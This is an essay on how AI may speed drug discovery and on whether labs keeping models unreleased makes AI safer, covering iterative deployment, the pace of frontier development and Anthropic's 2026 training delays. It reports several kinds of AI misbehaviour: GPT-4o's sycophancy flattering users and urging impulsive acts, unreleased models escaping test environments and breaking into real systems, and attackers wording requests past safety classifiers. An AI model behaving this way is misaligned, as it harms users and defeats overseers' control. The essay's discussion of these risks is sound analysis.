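Clinical development of a drug takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The work before trials takes another four and a half years, for a total of 12.8. If every project finished that early work in 18 months, as Insilico's did, the total would fall to 9.8 years, and AI would have saved three years, or a little under a quarter. The true saving is probably smaller, because Insilico's 18 months didn't include all the animal tests.

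Hassabis told Fortune that searching for drugs by computer is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a wet lab. Even if that search and the animal tests took no time, the 8.3 years of trials would remain. Shortening those trials by a third would save about 2.8 years, almost as much time as Insilico's speed saves.

In February 2026 he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, in which medicine "won't look like it does today" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). At the median speed, a drug has to enter phase I by late 2027 to reach patients within ten years of that forecast, and by late 2032 to reach them within fifteen. Drugs that chemists haven't designed yet could therefore arrive within fifteen years, but the ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on molecules that already exist. Many of these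 drugs would also have to succeed, and so far AI hasn't changed how often drugs succeed in phase II.

Amodei's compressed century assumes much more powerful AI than anyone has used in these trials, so the record doesn't refute it. His short-term hopes are modest. At the launch of Claude Science in June 2026, he said he hoped to see "some success" within a year in using AI to find new targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic releases Claude Science for automating research*. That success would help with choosing a target, the step that most often causes drugs to fail in phase II, but a new target would still need a molecule and then years of trials to show whether it works.

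Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, made the bluntest remark that day. After many "bold proclamations", he said, the industry now had to "show for patients that we actually are delivering real results". Novartis is also one of Isomorphic's partners, so he spoke as a customer of AI drug discovery as well as an Anthropic director.

### What a lab could speed up by putting science first

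A lab that put drug discovery ahead of products could start more projects sooner, and a drug that enters trials two years late usually reaches patients two years late. But it's hard to show that products have held back Isomorphic. Hassabis founded it a year before ChatGPT came out, and Alphabet has kept investing. The company's $7.7 billion would pay for about three approved drugs at the $2.6 billion estimate, or nearly nine at a more recent estimate of $879 million each. Hassabis also ran Gemini until August 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much that slowed Isomorphic, if at all.

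More compute would probably improve the molecules too. Evidence from phase I trials and IsoDDE suggests that money spent on models works best when it goes toward improving molecules. Based on results so far, this could cut up to about three years from a thirteen-year development path and perhaps raise a drug's chance of approval from one in fifteen to one in eight.

The last row of the table suggests that choosing better targets could do more, but models can't learn which targets matter from protein structures alone. They need data from patients and from experiments on diseased tissue, most of which is held by drug companies, hospitals and universities. Isomorphic has begun looking for partners to help it understand how diseases work. A frontier lab could also pay for such data, but it would then be running a biomedical research programme in which chips were a minor cost.

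Regulators account for less of the delay than people often assume. They approve about 92% of the drugs submitted to them, and the American regulator aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about a year, so abolishing that review would save about a year at most. Regulators affect the timetable more through the evidence they require, but most of that evidence is needed to show whether the drug works, which companies repeatedly misjudge. In one study of 640 phase III programmes, more than half failed, most of them because the drug did not work well enough.

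Some of the time lost in trials is administrative, and ordinary AI products could help with that. About a quarter of cancer trials fail to enrol enough patients for a reliable result, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*. A model that finds eligible patients in hospital records could shorten such trials, and a lab could build one without doing any biology. Recruitment is the kind of work surrounding research that Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Once patients were enrolled, though, doctors would still have to follow them for just as many months.

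## Whether holding products back makes AI safer, 2022 to 2026

Unlike drug companies, which have to convince a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it, AI labs mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. People in the field disagree about whether releasing models early makes the technology safer. This disagreement matters to the choice between science and products because Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab for longer partly so that researchers could take more care. Sutskever had a similar reason for planning to sell nothing until his company had built superintelligence.

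### Why OpenAI releases models early

OpenAI follows a policy of iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes problems and applies what it learns to the next, stronger model. The policy assumes that a lab can't find every fault by itself and that society needs practice with weaker systems before it encounters powerful ones.

OpenAI had some evidence for the first assumption by 2022, after two years of selling access to its models. It had prepared mainly for people using GPT-3 to write disinformation, but in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* it reported other kinds of misuse that it hadn't foreseen or hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products.

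Altman made the case for the second assumption in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview from around October 2025. "Society and technology have to co-evolve," he said, and a lab can't just drop AGI on the world at the end. He recalled that people ignored OpenAI's talk of AGI until ChatGPT came out, then suddenly cared a great deal. He expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology", and thought society would develop guardrails in response, as it had with earlier inventions.

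The argument for releasing products depends on progress coming in small steps, as OpenAI acknowledged in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, a lab would learn little about it from today's models, and it would make sense to treat them with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of models, each helping to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

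Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in that post. OpenAI had presented its caution over GPT-2 as a result of its old way of thinking. But it released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, which looks a lot like iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage also objected that the post biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Critics would find that standard hard to meet if, as OpenAI says, some of the evidence only appears after release.

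### What users found in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it became far too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update came from the scores used to train the model. OpenAI had added one based on users' feedback, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main score. The update did well in automated tests and a limited trial with users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt slightly off", according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI forum, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results. It has since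 said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

Public use exposed this fault within days, but OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong, so a more cautious lab could have caught it without releasing anything. Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. Altman told a16z that excessive flattery was easy to fix technically, and that a lot of users wanted it back.

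More serious harm can take much longer to come to light. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Fortune reported that they alleged GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency to agree had led to his death, after months of conversation that began in September 2024. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying in a court filing covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it.

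Other families have sued. In one complaint, described by the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, the plaintiffs attack iterative deployment itself, alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market under a strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happened. A Canadian mother who sued in June 2026 alleges that the company's safety systems failed to step in over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

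These are allegations, but they suggest a limit to what labs can learn by releasing products. Millions of people could see the flattery at once and complain about it in public, whereas nobody else sees one vulnerable person's private conversations. The first users may also be harmed before a lab learns of a problem. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, correcting the model afterwards would not undo the harm.

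### Do products cause the race?

Critics of early release worry less about faults in any one product than about how a successful product affects other labs. Rivals see that there is a market, and investors pay for more chips. Labs then have to match each other's releases, which leaves less time for safety work. Google's reaction to ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 in 2025 both fit this pattern.

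In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Sutskever and others commented in support. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that labs had to improve their models more slowly.

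Amodei wants to counter bad competition with a good kind, which he calls the Race to the Top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few of these messages those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works best for the leading lab and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the approach a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible.

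Without products the race would probably be slower, since customers now pay for most of Anthropic's research, but it wouldn't end. Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion without selling anything. Labs could still automate AI research solely for their own use, which is what the employees' statement was about, and countries would still compete.

### Models that only their makers can use

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Employees were debating whether such models should ever be released, and some thought the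 companies should stop training new ones.

Unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, Mills reported, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a goal, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). None of this required a product launch, which calls into question the idea that research in a lab can proceed with care.

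Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Independent researchers, journalists and competitors can look for faults in a model once it is on sale, but while it stays in the lab, mainly employees can, and they depend on the company for their jobs. Still, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how researchers helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. But OpenAI also fired three employees that autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

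Anthropic has tried a compromise by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have. This lets a small number of outsiders scrutinize models without a release. It does not serve Altman's other aim of giving the public time to adapt, because if the strongest models stay inside the labs, the public can adapt only to weaker ones.

### Narrow tools in place of general agents

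Some researchers want to avoid this dilemma by building a different kind of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued for this in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human". He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task, but it can't do others or act by itself. Aguirre wants more tools like it, and he wants governments to cap the compute that anyone can use to train or run a model, so that nobody builds a system with all three properties.

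Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. It would know about many subjects but have no goals of its own. One part would come up with theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to check what an ordinary AI agent planned to do and block anything too risky.

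Aguirre's plan would hold back science more now than when he published it. General-purpose models have since produced the Unique Games proof, the matrix multiplication results and the Riemann proof, which a strict cap on such models could have prevented. The cap would have hindered weather forecasting and protein structure prediction less, since specialised models still lead in those fields.

Bengio's plan fits the recent record better because it limits what the AI does, not how much it knows. AlphaEvolve already works a little like this, since its language model only suggests programs and a separate evaluator scores them. Proving a theorem also doesn't require an AI to act in the world. The plan is harder to apply to research in which models carried out many steps on their own, such as GPT-6.2's protein designs and Anthropic's enzyme search. Someone could also turn a question-answering system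 into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it.

Labs would also have to stop selling agents, which bring in much of the money, while their competitors kept selling them. OpenAI has suggested an option that would cost a lab less. It wrote that if a model ever becomes too dangerous to release, the company might keep the AI itself and release "tools, systems, or technologies developed by the AI". Some insiders told Mills that labs should similarly keep their strongest models and release products for science, mathematics and business. Users would get narrow tools, but the general agent that worries Aguirre and Bengio would still exist.

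### Science has dangerous uses too

A lab that gave up chatbots for biology would not necessarily be safer. Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that "instead of finding cures, you could end up finding toxins with those same systems" if someone inverted the systems' goals. He said it was very hard to give good actors access while keeping bad ones out.

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described a test in which they took a drug-design model that penalised toxic molecules and switched it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents. The researchers didn't make any of them, which would have been much harder. But their model was a specialised scientific one, not a chatbot, so being narrow does not by itself make a model safe.

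Research on AI itself may carry the largest risk. In recursive self-improvement, AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing this as a spectrum. It runs from routine jobs that labs have given to AI for years, such as speeding up calculations on their chips, to a model building its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this extreme may be possible soon and that no company should try it. If research speeds up in this way, so does everything that depends on it, including dangerous skills in biology and hacking. A lab that puts science first and sells nothing could still take this path faster than a company that uses half its chips to serve customers.

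### Several layers of safeguards

The labs protect their models with several defences at once, so an attacker has to get past all of them. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before launch, monitors their use afterwards and guards its own systems against intruders. Anthropic also screens for misuse with classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers, and reserves Mythos for approved users in biology and security.

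Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's training lets through one dangerous request in ten and a classifier misses one in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one request in a hundred would get past both. The true figure would be higher because attackers look for wording that gets past both. Stricter screening also blocks more legitimate work, such as vaccine research. Product companies face these problems every day, but a lab that offers its model only to scientists would still need safeguards against misuse by those scientists, thieves and its own staff. Classifiers also don't stop a model from escaping a test environment. Preventing that takes better training, monitoring and security inside the lab.

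### What Anthropic slowed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

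Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. It had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its controls. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable.

Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of two of these decisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The estimates are medians from a model of how AI research might speed up.

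| Decision | What slows | What carries on | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause general release | New products for the public | Research and sales of existing models | No estimate |
| Limit staff use of one model | Some work inside Anthropic | Testing, and work with other models | No estimate |
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | The next model | Other research | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before capabilities research | Research using the newest model | Research using the previous one | About 2 to 4 weeks, if kept up for every model |

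The release pause slows products but may help research for a while, because it frees chips that would have served a new model's customers. Altman told a16z that OpenAI almost always puts research ahead of products when it is short of chips. A long pause, though, would reduce the revenue that pays for Anthropic's research. Investors didn't seem worried. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news.

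Lifland estimates that the training delay sets research back by only about 6% of the delay's length. Researchers can keep testing ideas while they wait, and the chips don't have to sit idle. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, so that a gap was due anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but the security and alignment teams still get six more weeks before the next model's training begins, which was the delay's stated purpose.

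The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept doing this, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of Claude would add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate when the company could abandon the project. Amodei rejects stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes that it can be built safely.

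Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, compared with 37 days for Anthropic's version. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts of something nobody has seen have wide margins of error, and Lifland's group openly favours a much longer slowdown. It would rather limit the compute that labs can spend on AI research, which would slow the work whichever model was doing it.
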